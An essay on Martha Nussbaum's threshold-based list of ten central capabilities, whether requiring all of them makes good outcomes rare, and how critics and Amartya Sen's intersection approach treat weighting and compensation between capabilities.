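# Capability lists with minimum thresholds, and whether requiring all of them makes good futures rare

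## Capabilities, Nussbaum's list of ten, and what it means to require them all

The capability approach judges how well people's lives go, and how good their societies are, by what people are able to do and to be. Economists often use income for this purpose, and utilitarians use happiness. The economist Amartya Sen developed the approach from the 1970s onwards as an alternative to both, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built a partial theory of justice on it. In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) names ten "central capabilities" and holds that a society is not fully just unless every citizen has at least a minimum level, or threshold, of each one. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns (2017) explains in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice* that Sen declines to fix such a list because he thinks the people a policy affects should decide which capabilities count.

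Nussbaum's requirement is conjunctive, meaning that a society meets it only by meeting every part. One worry about such standards is that each added part makes success rarer. If a good future had to satisfy a long list of these requirements, perhaps few futures would be good. Nussbaum does not claim this. She applies the list to the constitutions and policies of nations and does not offer it as a measure of how good a whole future would be, so anyone who tests futures against it is extending her theory. How serious the worry is depends first on what the standard requires, and of whom.

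### Opportunities and achievements

A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as being well nourished, voting or raising children. A capability is the real opportunity to have that functioning if one chooses it. Nussbaum uses the standard example of a starving person and a fasting person. Both go without food, so their nutritional functioning is the same, but only the fasting person has the capability to be well nourished, because they could choose to eat.

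A capability is a real opportunity, which takes more than a legal right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) describes a woman who has the legal right to vote but lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no means of getting there, so she has the formal freedom to vote but lacks the capability. Resources are no better a guide to capability than legal rights. A bicycle gives mobility to someone who has learned to ride, in a place with decent roads, where custom allows people like her to cycle. Such conditions, which capability theorists call "conversion factors", are the main reason for not measuring income alone. Two people with equal incomes can have very different opportunities if one has to spend much of the money on a wheelchair.

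Nussbaum makes opportunities the goal, rather than achievements, out of respect for people who disagree about how to live. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (2003), she gives the case of the American Amish, who believe it is wrong to take part in politics. They can support everyone's right to vote, but compulsory voting would violate their convictions. She allows some exceptions. A state may make children attend school, since their adult capabilities depend on it. A state must also treat its citizens with respect, rather than just give them the option of being respected. She imagines a government that gives every citizen a penny and humiliates those who don't pay it back, and she rejects the arrangement even though everyone had a choice.

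One practical problem is that functionings are much easier to observe than opportunities. Nussbaum infers from the many people who take part in politics in the Indian state of Gujarat that the state has extended political capabilities widely, but she grants that someone could be fully able to vote and stay at home. Robeyns describes a partial remedy, the "refined functioning", whose description includes the available alternatives. Fasting then counts as a different functioning from starving, because a person who fasts could have eaten.

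Nussbaum also distinguishes three kinds of capability. Basic capabilities are the innate faculties that make later development possible, such as a newborn's potential for language. Internal capabilities are developed traits and skills, such as the ability to argue a political case. Combined capabilities are internal capabilities together with the political, social and economic conditions that allow a person to use them. A state that teaches its citizens to think about politics and then censors them has produced the internal capability without the combined one. On her account, some Indian states have the opposite problem, because they allow anyone to participate in politics but their schools and health services leave many people unable to do so.

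The thresholds apply to combined capabilities and are the same regardless of innate talent. People who need more help to reach the minimum should get it. Robeyns objects to the vocabulary but not the distinctions. She says internal capabilities would be better described as "skills, talents, character traits and abilities" because they are not opportunities. "Basic capabilities" is a worse term, since most of the literature uses it for the ability to reach the minimum levels needed to escape poverty. From here on, "capability" means a combined capability.

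### The ten central capabilities

Nussbaum's list is as follows, with her longer descriptions cut down to a line each.

1. **Life.** Living a life of normal length, without dying prematurely.
2. **Bodily health.** Having good health, including reproductive health, with adequate food and shelter.
3. **Bodily integrity.** Moving about freely, being safe from assault (at home as well as outside it), and having choice in sex and reproduction.
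4. **Senses, imagination and thought.** Thinking, imagining and creating, with an adequate education behind one and with freedom of expression and worship.
5. **Emotions.** Loving, grieving and feeling gratitude or justified anger, without a development stunted by fear.
6. **Practical reason.** Forming one's own idea of a good life and planning by it.
7. **Affiliation.** Living with others and caring about them, and having the social conditions for self-respect, which include protection from discrimination.
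8. **Other species.** Living in relation to animals, plants and the natural world.
9. **Play.** Laughing and enjoying recreation.
10. **Control over one's environment.** Taking part in political decisions, and being able to hold property and seek work on equal terms with others.

Nussbaum's list has ten headings, but that number is a poor guide to how many separate requirements the standard contains. Several headings contain more than one requirement, so a full count could go well past ten. A person can satisfy part of a heading while failing the rest. She may be free to travel but unsafe at home, or able to vote but barred from owning land. The headings also overlap. Nussbaum thinks that practical reason and affiliation run through all the others, so that feeding people well while giving them no say over their own nutrition amounts to caring for them as one cares for infants. A person without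 practical reason therefore falls short under several headings at once.

Nussbaum bases the list on human dignity, arguing that some living conditions allow people a life worthy of their dignity and others do not. She concedes that dignity is too vague to support a theory by itself, so each candidate for the list needs its own argument. There is no such argument for the ability to whistle "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on one's head, but there is one for play. Many women work at a paid job and then come home to all of the housework and care, and this "double day" crowds out their health, friendships and part in politics. She also says that play and the free use of imagination are part of what makes a human life worthwhile, apart from anything they lead to.

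Nussbaum uses dignity to explain what belongs on the list, and John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus to explain why people of different faiths and philosophies should accept it. In such a consensus, citizens who disagree about the ultimate purpose of life endorse the same political principles, each for their own reasons. She therefore offers the list as a "module" without metaphysical foundations. She words the items abstractly so that each nation can fill in the detail, and she expects to revise them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*, she treated the list as fixed in the mid-1990s but later gave up that position.

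Whether the two justifications fit together is disputed. *Public Reason and the Central Human Capabilities* (2025) discusses a criticism by Iris van Domselaar, who notes that Nussbaum presents the ten items as the outcome of philosophical reflection about what is right, but leaves their detailed content to a consensus that must not favour any moral doctrine. When citizens disagree about whether a policy respects human dignity, the consensus method cannot identify which side is right. Two people can therefore accept the same list and still disagree about whether a society satisfies it, at least until a legislature or court has spelled out the items. The objection does not show that any item on the list is mistaken.

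### The threshold rule

Suppose someone has spelled them out. Write x(i,j) for the level of capability j that person i has, and t(j) for the threshold in that capability. A society then meets the standard only if

x(i,j) ≥ t(j) for every person i and every capability j.

Nussbaum doesn't use this notation, but it directly expresses her claim that respect for dignity requires an ample threshold level of all ten capabilities for every citizen. A society must meet this standard to be fully just, but meeting it may not be enough. Her theory takes no position, for example, on how much inequality is acceptable above the minimum.

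The rule requires every person to reach the threshold for every capability. Someone who clears nine thresholds and misses the tenth does not meet the requirement, because Nussbaum denies that a surplus in one capability can make up for a shortfall in another. Similarly, millions of people above a threshold cannot make up for one person below it. Her reason for this is that each person is an end, and nobody's capabilities are merely a means to someone else's. For the same reason, she criticises governments that support "the family" as a single unit without asking how each member is doing.

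Requiring every person to meet every threshold makes the standard strict far more than the length of the list does. In a country of five million people, the formula contains fifty million conditions, and a single failure breaks it. If we read it literally, it is hard to think of any country that has ever passed. Nussbaum's wording also allows a softer reading, since she speaks throughout of entitlements that a political order must *secure* to people and that give them a claim against their government. The test might then be whether institutions guarantee the minimum to everyone and correct failures, which a society could do even in a year when some failures occurred. The formula alone doesn't settle which reading is correct, and the choice greatly affects how often we should expect a society to pass.

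The numbers x(i,j) in the formula need no common scale, because the rule only requires knowing, for each capability separately, whether a person is above or below the threshold. This fits Nussbaum's view that the ten capabilities cannot be reduced to one measure. The thresholds are not always fixed amounts. Nussbaum holds that only equality is adequate for voting and religious freedom, so a system that gave women half as many votes as men would insult them even if half a vote were enough. In such cases, each person's threshold is whatever everybody else has. She thinks housing is different, and that decent housing for all may be enough even if some people have better houses. Within limits, she leaves it to each nation to set the levels.

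Requiring permanence would extend the condition to every time, as well as every person and every capability. If x(i,j,s) is person i's level of capability j at time s, and t(j) is the threshold for that capability, the condition becomes x(i,j,s) ≥ t(j) for all i, j and s. Nussbaum does not state this requirement. The nearest idea in her book is capability security, which she takes from the philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner De-Shalit. It means that a person should be able to count on keeping a capability in future. Her example is Vasanti, a woman in Gujarat who had left an abusive husband and was living on a loan from her brothers. The loan gave her options in health and work, but her brothers could have called it in at any moment. She replaced it with a loan from the Self Employed Women's Association, which she could keep as long as she worked and made the payments.

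A person can keep her options for life without ever being secure in them. If Vasanti's brothers had never asked for their money, she would have kept hers but still been at their mercy throughout. Robeyns reports Wolff and De-Shalit's view that the risk of losing a functioning makes a person's situation worse even if the loss never happens. She adds that the usual definition treats an opportunity as something a person either has or lacks, whereas real opportunities come in degrees. For example, an equally talented man and woman may both be able to succeed in a profession, but the man may be more likely to. A yes-or-no threshold hides this difference unless whoever sets it also states how likely success has to be.

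### One at a time, or all together

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a poor single parent with few skills, in a society without decent public services. The parent can take a job with long hours and a long commute and earn enough to feed the family, or stay at home and give the children the attention they need. The parent can achieve either of these functionings, but not both together. To use invented figures, suppose that 80 hours a week remain after sleep and other necessities, that the job and commute take 50, and that proper care of the children takes 45. Either fits into the week, but doing both would take 95 hours.

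A possible life is a combination of functionings open to a person, and b(j) is the level that life b includes in area j. A person can reach the thresholds *separately* if, for every area j, some possible life b has b(j) ≥ t(j). A person can reach them *jointly* if a single possible life b has b(j) ≥ t(j) for every j. Anyone who can reach them jointly can reach them separately, but the reverse does not hold, as the example of the single parent shows.

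The terminology makes this mistake easier. Robeyns explains that in the earliest writing on the subject, a person had only one "capability", meaning the whole set of combinations open to her. Nussbaum and most later authors speak of capabilities in the plural, one for each functioning. The plural is more convenient, but it makes people more likely to check each capability separately, and the parent would then be credited with one for work and another for family life.

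Nussbaum's standard only makes sense on the joint reading. She describes poor single mothers in the United States who have to choose between good care for their children and a decent standard of living, because some welfare rules oblige them to take full-time work even where no good childcare exists. She thinks this wrongs them. If having each opportunity separately were enough, they would have no complaint. The joint reading requires only that reaching the minimum in one area not prevent a person from reaching it in another. It doesn't require every pair of activities, such as being a hermit and being mayor, to be compatible.

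The same problem arises between people. One person's choices change the options of others, as Robeyns notes, so an opportunity open to each person may not be open to everyone at once. If a town has one nursery place and fifty parents who need it, any one of them may be able to get it, but forty-nine will go without. Nussbaum's standard covers every person, so it must require a single arrangement of society that gives everyone all ten capabilities at once.

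### Four ways to combine the dimensions

Requiring every threshold to be met is one of several ways to combine many dimensions into one overall judgment. The table compares it with three others for three imagined societies. For this example, we use only three capabilities, score each from 0 to 10, set every threshold at 5, and assume that everyone within a society has the same scores.

| Society | Health | Education | Political control | Sum | Product | Minimum | All thresholds met? |
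|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 1 | 21 | 100 | 1 | No |
| B | 9 | 7 | 4 | 20 | 252 | 4 | No |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 125 | 5 | Yes |

Society A ranks first by the sum, although its citizens have almost no say in how they are governed. B ranks first by the product and C by the minimum, and only C meets all the thresholds. The rankings differ because each rule lets one good substitute for another at a different rate. Under the sum, a point of health is always worth a point of political control. Under the product, the rate depends on the society's current scores. For example, an extra point of political control in B adds 63 to the product, while an extra point of health adds only 28. If any score is zero, the product is zero. Under the minimum, only the lowest score counts.

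The economist Marc Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, treats these three rules as members of one family. For scores a, b and c, the general formula is

M = ((aʳ + bʳ + cʳ) / 3)^(1/r).

With r = 1 this is the ordinary average, which ranks societies in the same order as the sum. As r approaches 0 it becomes the geometric average, which ranks them in the same order as the product, and as r falls without limit it approaches the minimum. (Fleurbaey writes r as 1 − 1/σ, where σ measures how easily one dimension can substitute for another.) The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) used the ordinary average in its Human Development Index, which covers health, education and income, until it changed the formula in 2010. It now uses the geometric average, as described in its *HDR25 Technical Notes* (2025). Fleurbaey defends the change, arguing that development should be balanced.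 He adds that the zero point in such a formula should mark a condition so catastrophic that nothing else matters, and he doesn't think illiteracy qualifies, since people can have rather rich lives without being able to read.

The all-thresholds rule does not belong to this family. Like the minimum, it allows no compensation, but it also ignores everything about a score except whether it meets the threshold. Raising C to 9 in every column would not change the rule's verdict. Raising B's political control from 4 to 5 would move B from failing to passing, though this is a small change by any of the other measures. The rule also cannot rank B above A, since both fail. Nussbaum says that governments unable to bring everyone up to a threshold should move people closer to it straight away, for instance by equalising access to primary school before they can offer secondary school to all. Following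 that advice requires comparing failures with one another, which the threshold rule cannot do without a second rule that ranks them.

The table assumes there are no differences between people. Fleurbaey accounts for them with a nested formula, W(U₁(x₁), …, Uₙ(xₙ)), in which each U combines the dimensions of one person's life and W combines the persons. The choices of U and W are independent, so one could require all ten thresholds within each life and then report the share of the population that passes. Nussbaum's standard requires every person to meet all ten. The Human Development Index averages across people first, using national figures such as life expectancy and mean years of schooling, and then combines the dimensions. A country with the same averages as C could have half its people at 8 in every column and the other half at 2. Its index would be the same as C's, even though half its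 population would be below all three thresholds.

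## Why a surplus in one capability cannot make up for a shortfall in another

Society A in the table above fails the threshold rule because its citizens have almost no political control, and no improvement in their health could make it pass. Nussbaum defends this strictness by arguing that the capabilities differ in kind and that people are entitled to each of them. Her argument depends more on entitlement than she suggests.

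### The argument, premise by premise

Nussbaum doesn't number her premises, but the argument in *Creating Capabilities* runs roughly like this.

1. The capabilities that matter most to people differ from one another in quality, and not just in quantity.
2. Nobody can put things that differ in quality on a single numerical scale without distorting them.
3. Each of the ten central capabilities matters for its own sake, and a life worthy of human dignity requires an ample level of every one.
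4. Each citizen can claim from her government, as an entitlement, whatever dignity requires.
5. Nobody can settle a claim to one thing by supplying a different thing.
6. So a government that leaves someone below one threshold still owes her that capability, whatever else it has given her.

She supports premise 5 by appealing to constitutional law. If a government violates a constitutional right to religious freedom, the victim has a claim even if she is comfortable, well fed and secure in every other capability, and the government can't settle that claim with money.

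Chamberlain (2021), in *The Capabilities Approach to Well-being*, offers a way to defend Premise 2 against the objection that statisticians combine health and education into one number every year. He argues that an index that always produces a complete ranking, by trading one kind of capability against another, doesn't measure what Sen and Nussbaum mean by capabilities. He still thinks such an index can be a useful rough guide, for instance in identifying poverty.

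### Where the ban on compensation comes from

The argument is easier to assess if we separate three claims. *Incommensurability* means that the capabilities have no common unit. *Non-compensation* means that no surplus in one makes up for a shortfall in another. *Equal urgency* means that no capability ranks ahead of the rest. Non-compensation does not follow from incommensurability, though Nussbaum gives that impression by moving in consecutive sentences from the diversity of the capabilities to the ban on substituting one for another.

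A surplus in one capability can make up for a shortfall in another even where the two have no common unit. Suppose that no single exchange rate between health and political control is correct, but that extreme rates are unreasonable. Any weight on health from 0.3 to 0.7 is acceptable, with the remainder on political control. Both thresholds are 5. Society P scores 10 for health and 4 for political control, and society Q scores 5 for each. Q's weighted score is always 5, while P's ranges from 5.8 when health has a weight of 0.3 to 8.2 when it has a weight of 0.7. P therefore does better at every acceptable rate, even though it is below the threshold for political control. The two goods still have no common unit, since a society R that scores 5 for health and 9 for political control would beat P when the weight on health is 0.3 (7.8 to 5.8) and lose to it when the weight is 0.7 (6.2 to 8.2).

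A surplus can fail to make up for a shortfall even when both are measured in a common unit, such as money. If I owe £100 to each of ten neighbours and pay £1,000 to one of them, I have paid the right total, but I still owe £100 to each of the other nine. The overpayment doesn't cancel those debts because each neighbour has a separate claim.

Non-compensation therefore depends on premises 3 to 5. Premises 1 and 2 still help by explaining why there should be ten claims. If all the capabilities were just means to happiness, it would be natural to give people a single claim to happiness and let governments meet it however they liked.

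Stein's (2009) utilitarian critique of Nussbaum reaches a similar conclusion by asking which exchanges her theory forbids. Nussbaum says that we shouldn't give up emotional health to get a great deal of employment opportunity. Stein points out that this holds only if emotional health would fall below its threshold. If someone is well above that threshold and below the one for employment, the theory requires the exchange. The same is true within a single capability, where incommensurability isn't an issue. He concludes that Nussbaum makes the capabilities commensurable across the threshold, because anything below it counts for infinitely more than anything above it. "Commensurable" seems the wrong word, since ranking one class of claims above another doesn't supply a unit for measuring both. But he is right that the threshold is what blocks the exchange.

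A formula shows how it does so. Define a person's shortfall in capability j as

d(j) = max(0, t(j) − x(j)),

where x(j) is her level and t(j) is the threshold. With a threshold of 5, someone at level 5 and someone at level 10 both have a shortfall of zero. The surplus has dropped out before anyone starts adding, so there is nothing left to set against a shortfall elsewhere.

Although Nussbaum holds that a surplus in one capability cannot make up for a shortfall in another, she allows some capabilities to take priority, for example because they help to secure others. Vasanti's loan did this by helping her to earn a living and take part in politics. Similarly, a hospital treats a bleeding patient before one with a broken wrist, but it still owes the second patient treatment.

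### Tragic choice

If every capability is an entitlement, a government or a family may face a choice in which every option violates one. Nussbaum (2000), in *The Costs of Tragedy*, says people should ask two questions about such a choice. The "obvious question" is what to do. The "tragic question" is whether any option is free from serious moral wrongdoing. Cost-benefit analysis, which adds up each option's advantages and disadvantages, helps with the obvious question. She argues that it doesn't help anyone ask or answer the tragic one, and that it often hides the tragedy by making the obvious question seem like the only one.

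Nussbaum's main example in *Creating Capabilities* is poor parents in India who feel they must keep a child out of school because the family can't survive without the child's wages. To use invented figures, suppose the family needs 100 rupees a day for food, and the parents earn 85 and the child 15. If the child works, everyone eats but the child gets no education. If the child goes to school, the family is 15 rupees short.

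A cost-benefit analyst might well recommend that the child work, since hunger is the more immediate danger. Nussbaum need not dispute the recommendation, but she objects to treating the child's lost education as simply a large loss outweighed by a larger benefit. Nobody would have to bear this loss in a fully just society, and it remains a wrong to the child even if the parents have made the best choice open to them.

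This also separates tragedy from indecision. Nussbaum reads Sen as holding that the alternatives in tragic cases can't be ranked, and she disagrees. In Aeschylus' *Seven against Thebes*, Eteocles can either kill his brother or let the city be destroyed. The destruction of the city is clearly worse, so the options can be ranked, but killing his brother is still a horrible wrong.

The tragic question is useful because it directs attention to whatever forced the choice. The state of Kerala introduced flexible school hours and a free midday meal worth more to families than the wages their children lost. In the invented example, a meal that saves the family 20 rupees would leave it with the equivalent of 105 while the child is at school, so both needs are met. Nussbaum credits the programme with nearly eliminating illiteracy there, and reports that India's Supreme Court later made the meal mandatory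 in all government schools. She applies the same reasoning to American women who give up jobs to look after relatives, and suggests family leave and public care as remedies.

A defender of cost-benefit analysis could answer that the school meal is just a third option, which a competent analyst would have included. That seems fair, but analysts usually compare the options they are given, and a person who believes that both options would wrong the child has a reason to look for another. The tragic question is less useful where no institution could remove the conflict. Nussbaum says there will "usually" be a way out if the list is wise and the thresholds are reasonable, so a conflict that persists despite every effort may be a sign that a threshold is too high.

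### Can a life go well without some of the ten?

Richard Arneson, in *Perfectionism and Politics* (2000), objected that a life can go very well even if it entirely lacks some of the items on the list. If a mathematician has close friends, a happy marriage and work she loves, but no interest in animals or the natural world, her other goods seem to make up for what she is missing. The objection doesn't assume that well-being is a matter of taste. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* lists Arneson among the writers who accept a list of objective goods.

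The usual reply is that Nussbaum requires opportunities, not their use, so it doesn't matter that the mathematician never enjoys the natural world, as long as she could. This answers her case and those of ascetics and hermits, but not the case of a second mathematician who lives exactly the same life and never had the option. Nussbaum would say that the second mathematician lacks something valuable, because options are worth having in themselves and not only for their best use. Still, it is hard to believe that an option she would never have taken makes much difference to how well her life goes.

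A better answer for Nussbaum is that the list was never meant to measure how well a life goes. In *Aristotle, Politics, and Human Capabilities*, a reply to Arneson and three other critics, Nussbaum (2000) wrote that politics shouldn't endorse any comprehensive view of ethical value. She can therefore agree that the second mathematician's life goes very well, and add that the mathematician's society has denied her something it owed her. Non-compensation is then a claim about what people are owed, which Arneson's example doesn't refute.

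Nussbaum does not apply her list to whole futures, and anyone who does can't use this answer. How good a future is presumably depends a good deal on how well people's lives go. If flourishing in nine areas can make up for having nothing in the tenth, a future that fails one threshold might still be excellent, and an argument about entitlements can't rule that out.

The distinction between an opportunity and its use also suits some people poorly. In *Capabilities for All?*, Begon (2017) argues that Nussbaum's theory can fail people who don't value a listed functioning or can't perform it. It may give them a right to opportunities they can't use, but no right to the ones they need for the life they want. Or it may offer them treatment that implies their way of life is inferior, which is how a deaf person content to live in sign language might see an offer to restore his hearing. Begon would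 keep a list of central areas of life but define each capability as the opportunity to exercise control in that area, rather than to perform a particular functioning. Under her proposal, a surplus in one capability still can't make up for a shortfall in another, but what counts as a shortfall changes.

A further question is whether people may make the forbidden exchange for themselves. Stein imagines a government that gives everyone enough money to reach all the thresholds and lets them spend it as they like. They might all choose to be far above some thresholds and below others, and be happier for it. He raises this as a possible objection but doesn't think it is a strong one, because he doubts that cash is a good substitute for programmes such as universal health coverage. He also notes an ambiguity. If a woman could have bought health insurance but spent the money on something else, perhaps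 she had the health capability all along. On that reading, she may trade her own health for other things, but her government may not do it for her. Nussbaum limits this freedom. She rules out slavery even by voluntary contract, and treats selling organs and using hard drugs as matters for reasonable disagreement.

### Whom to help when not everyone can reach the thresholds

Nussbaum gives no general rule for deciding whom to help when several people are below a threshold and there isn't enough money to help them all. Stein illustrates the problem with four people who will die early without help. If a normal lifespan is 80 years, his figures are as follows.

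| Who gets help | Age at death without help | Age at death with help | Total years gained | People who reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 35 | 5 | 0 |
| C and D | 78 each | 80 each | 4 | 2 |

A rule that maximises the benefit favours A. A rule that puts the worst-off first favours B, and a rule that gets as many people as possible over the threshold favours C and D. Nussbaum doesn't choose between these rules. She can't appeal to incommensurability here, because all four people fall short in the same capability and we can measure the shortfall in years.

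In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Nussbaum wrote that once a nation can't secure everything, what to do next is a "purely practical" question and not one of justice. Stein finds this hard to accept, and he is surely right. Deciding which patient gets a scarce organ is clearly a question of justice, even though every candidate is usually below any reasonable threshold for health.

When capabilities conflict, choosing between them still implies weights. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. The first would leave people 2 points short in health but not short in education, and the second would leave them 3 points short in education but not short in health. A government that picks the first has acted as though a point of health mattered less than one and a half times as much as a point of education. A minister may apply such weights without noticing, although anyone who designs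 a poverty index has to publish them.

Stein infers that Nussbaum herself quietly applies the utilitarian rule of spending money where it does the most good. She supports expensive individual help for disabled children in rich countries, but for poor countries she recommends primary schooling for all. Severely disabled children are below the thresholds in both, so the thresholds can't explain the difference. Stein's inference is plausible, but she could instead be trying to bring as many people as possible up to the threshold. If the same money would pay for one child's assistant or a teacher for thirty children, following that rule could also mean paying for the teacher.

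In Nussbaum's defence, she doesn't hide that someone has to do the weighing. In *Creating Capabilities* she says that her approach identifies what matters in hard cases but doesn't dictate final weights, and that democratic politics has to play a part in deciding. Besides telling governments to move people closer to the thresholds straight away, she suggests that they should often put scarce resources into a capability that promotes others. Neither piece of advice settles the case of A, B, C and D, but she could adopt any of the three rules without giving up non-compensation. A government could even minimise the weighted sum

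D = w(1)d(1) + w(2)d(2) + … + w(10)d(10),

where the w's are weights. One shortfall could then outweigh another, but a surplus would still count for nothing because it makes d(j) zero.

A harder problem is what Stein calls "insatiable entitlements". Some people will never reach a threshold no matter how much a government spends, though more spending could always help them a little. For example, no country can give everyone a life of normal length, but there is always another research project that might extend a few patients' lives by a week. If shortfalls have absolute priority, these claims come before everything that people above the thresholds want, and the government must keep taxing those people for as long as that raises more money. Stein quotes the philosopher Peter Singer, who calls it absurd that a society with one member below the minimum should spend all its resources on that person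 before it spends anything on improving other people's lives.

Lowering the thresholds doesn't help much. They are the same for everyone, so they would have to be extremely low before the most seriously ill people could reach them. Nussbaum also refuses to set lower thresholds for people with severe cognitive disabilities, such as Sesha, the philosopher Eva Feder Kittay's daughter, who can't reach some of them. Nussbaum thinks a separate standard would make it too easy for governments to avoid difficult and expensive obligations. She wants society to give Sesha as many of the capabilities as it can, through a guardian where necessary.

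The threshold rule looks more promising on the softer reading, which requires institutions to guarantee a minimum and correct failures. A patient with an incurable disease who received the care guaranteed to everyone would then have no complaint of injustice. Stein replies that this changes the theory. The first item on the list is the capability to live a life of normal length, whereas a guaranteed level of medical care is a resource. Anyone who adopts the softer reading has to accept that, for some people, justice requires less than the list suggests.

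Stein proposes making the priority less than absolute. This would avoid the absurdity Singer points out, but it would also allow a large enough surplus to make up for a shortfall. Suppose a point below the threshold counts for 100 times as much as a point above it. Then 101 points of surplus outweigh one point of shortfall, and raising the multiple to a million only increases the surplus needed.

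## Sen's refusal of a fixed list, and rankings that leave some pairs undecided

Nussbaum leaves the final weights to democratic politics, but she specifies in advance the ten capabilities a government must secure. Sen leaves both the list and the weights to public discussion. He also compares societies with one another instead of sorting them into those that meet a standard and those that fail it. If reasonable people could weigh the capabilities in ways that reverse a comparison, he leaves those two societies unranked. Adding capabilities therefore affects his method very differently from hers.

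### Why Sen won't fix a list

Sen objects to theorists drawing up a single fixed list of capabilities for every purpose, though he accepts lists in general and has written several. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004), he argues that people assess capabilities for many different purposes, that each purpose needs public discussion to select and weigh the relevant ones, and that our understanding of capabilities improves over time. He gave examples of all three points in a lecture published as *Human Rights and Capabilities* (2005).

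In 1989, the economist Mahbub ul Haq asked Sen to help design an index for comparing human development across the world. The index had to use existing statistics, so Sen accepted a very short list, which became the basis of the Human Development Index. Sen and the economist Jean Drèze used other lists to study hunger and India's economic and social record. A list that suits one of these purposes may be useless for another.

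Social conditions change too. When India became independent in 1947, it made sense to concentrate on elementary education and basic health, and not to worry much about whether everyone could communicate across the country. Sen thinks that internet access has become an important capability for all Indians since the internet spread. Even where conditions stay the same, people can discover something they had overlooked. Sen credits feminist economists with showing the importance of freedom from fixed family roles. A final list drawn up before they wrote would have given that freedom zero weight in every later assessment.

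People who agreed on a list would still have to decide how much weight to give each capability. They could try to avoid weights by using a *lexical* ordering, in which the smallest gain in the first capability counts for more than any gain in the second. Sen rejects this because neither nourishment nor shelter always comes first. Nourishment may deserve priority when people are dying of hunger, and shelter when most people eat well but sleep outdoors.

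Sen also denies that capabilities cover everything justice requires. Given equal care, women tend to live longer than men, so a government that aimed only to equalise the capability to live long would have a reason to give men more medical attention than women with the same illnesses. Sen thinks this would be unfair even if it equalised lifespans. On his view, even a perfect list of capabilities would be an incomplete test of a just society. Nussbaum can accept this, since she offers only a partial account of justice.

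Much of Sen's case does not apply to Nussbaum's list, for a similar reason. He warns against building a "grand mausoleum" to one final list, but she describes hers as open-ended and has revised it. He also calls her list extremely useful for specifying minimal rights against deprivation. They still disagree about whether a philosopher should recommend the same list to every nation before its citizens have discussed it.

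### Nussbaum's demand for content

A year before Sen's 2004 article, Nussbaum had criticised him in the same journal for praising freedom in general, and she doubted that promoting it was even a coherent project. The freedom of rich people to make large political donations reduces the value of everyone else's vote, and the freedom of businesses to pollute takes clean air away from their neighbours. Other freedoms are trivial. A motorcyclist might pay a good deal for the right to ride without a helmet, while many citizens would pay little for the right to vote, but only the vote is an entitlement of justice.

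At a public discussion in Bielefeld in 2001, Sen replied that freedom is always good in itself but people can use it badly, just as men can use their strength to beat women. Nussbaum found this unsatisfying because some freedoms, such as a husband's freedom to rape his wife without penalty, are unjust by definition.

Nussbaum concluded that anyone with a theory of justice has to say which freedoms it protects. If the theory entitles citizens only to "freedom" in general, nobody can use it to tell a just society from an unjust one. She also rejected the idea that each nation should justify its own list. She argued that girls have a claim to equal education whether or not their government agrees, and that Gandhi and Martin Luther King were justified in their demands long before most people accepted them. In her view, Sen has a list in practice, because his writings on health, education and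 political liberty already treat some capabilities as non-negotiable.

Nussbaum's argument is convincing against anyone who would accept whatever a nation decides, but Sen would not. He holds that a claim about rights must be able to survive open and informed scrutiny, and that its unpopularity under a regime that suppresses discussion doesn't count against it. He also wants outsiders to take part. Following Adam Smith, he thinks people need to look at their own customs from "a certain distance", and he applies this equally to the stoning of adulterous women under the Taliban and to capital punishment in the United States. These requirements answer the charge that he leaves justice to local opinion, but they also bring him closer to Nussbaum. No society has perfectly open discussion, so someone has to judge which claims would survive it, and that person will need arguments much like hers.

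Sen can also condemn many injustices without a list of minimum entitlements. If a country keeps girls out of school and could afford to admit them, he can say that admitting them would be more just. But without a threshold, he can't say how many years of schooling the state owes each girl. Nussbaum's argument therefore shows that a theory of justice needs some definite content, but not that the content has to be a list of minimums, let alone these ten.

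### Who should choose the capabilities

The dispute looks smaller if we separate the capability approach from the particular theories built on it. In her chapter *Critiques and Debates*, Robeyns uses this distinction to argue that nobody should expect one list from the approach itself, because a poverty survey and a theory of justice need different ones. Each theory does need a selection of capabilities. She reads Sen as accepting this, and as asking only that theorists seriously consider using a suitable procedure to make the selection.

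Robeyns describes several ways of selecting capabilities. Some theorists rely on philosophical argument and others on a procedure. For policy work, some recommend starting from the freedoms in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. For empirical research, she had earlier proposed selecting dimensions in a way that minimises bias. Researchers may be tempted, for example, to keep whatever existing surveys measure. If no survey has asked about violence at home, bodily integrity could drop out of the study without anyone deciding it was unimportant.

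Claassen (2011), in *Making Capability Lists*, defends using philosophy to choose the list. He argues that Sen's position needs philosophy too, since leaving the choice to democracy requires at least a theory of democracy. He also denies that a philosopher who writes a list bypasses democratic decisions, because she can draw on public debates and social research, recommend the list she thinks best, and respectfully disagree with citizens who reject it. Byskov (2017), in *Democracy, Philosophy, and the Selection of Capabilities*, replies that philosophers overestimate how much theory the selection needs. He would rather they looked for ways to strengthen the democratic process.

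Claassen seems right about the need for a theory of democracy. If women can't attend a village meeting, or critics of the headman fear a beating, the meeting's choice of capabilities has little authority over the people it left out. A democratic procedure therefore presupposes free speech, physical safety and enough education to follow the discussion, so anyone who relies on one has already accepted a short list of capabilities. That list would cover only part of Nussbaum's, because citizens can fairly discuss whether to include play, or living in relation to other species, without already having those capabilities.

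### The intersection approach, step by step

If a fair discussion produces a list of capabilities but no agreement on their weights, Sen's method is to act on the rankings that hold under everyone's weights. This is known as the intersection approach.

1. Score each option on every capability that matters for the purpose.
2. Collect all the sets of weights that reasonable people could defend.
3. Rank the options separately under each set of weights.
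4. Rank option x above option y overall only if x comes out ahead under every set.
5. Leave all the other pairs undecided.

In symbols, let W be the collection of reasonable sets of weights, where each w in W contains n weights that add up to 1. Then x ranks above y if

w(1)x(1) + … + w(n)x(n) > w(1)y(1) + … + w(n)y(n) for every w in W.

The result is a partial ordering, a ranking that leaves some pairs of options unranked. The method is named for keeping only the judgments common to all the separate rankings. The earlier comparison of societies P, Q and R used the same reasoning. The method differs from the "intersection rule" in poverty measurement, which counts people as poor only if they are deprived in every dimension.

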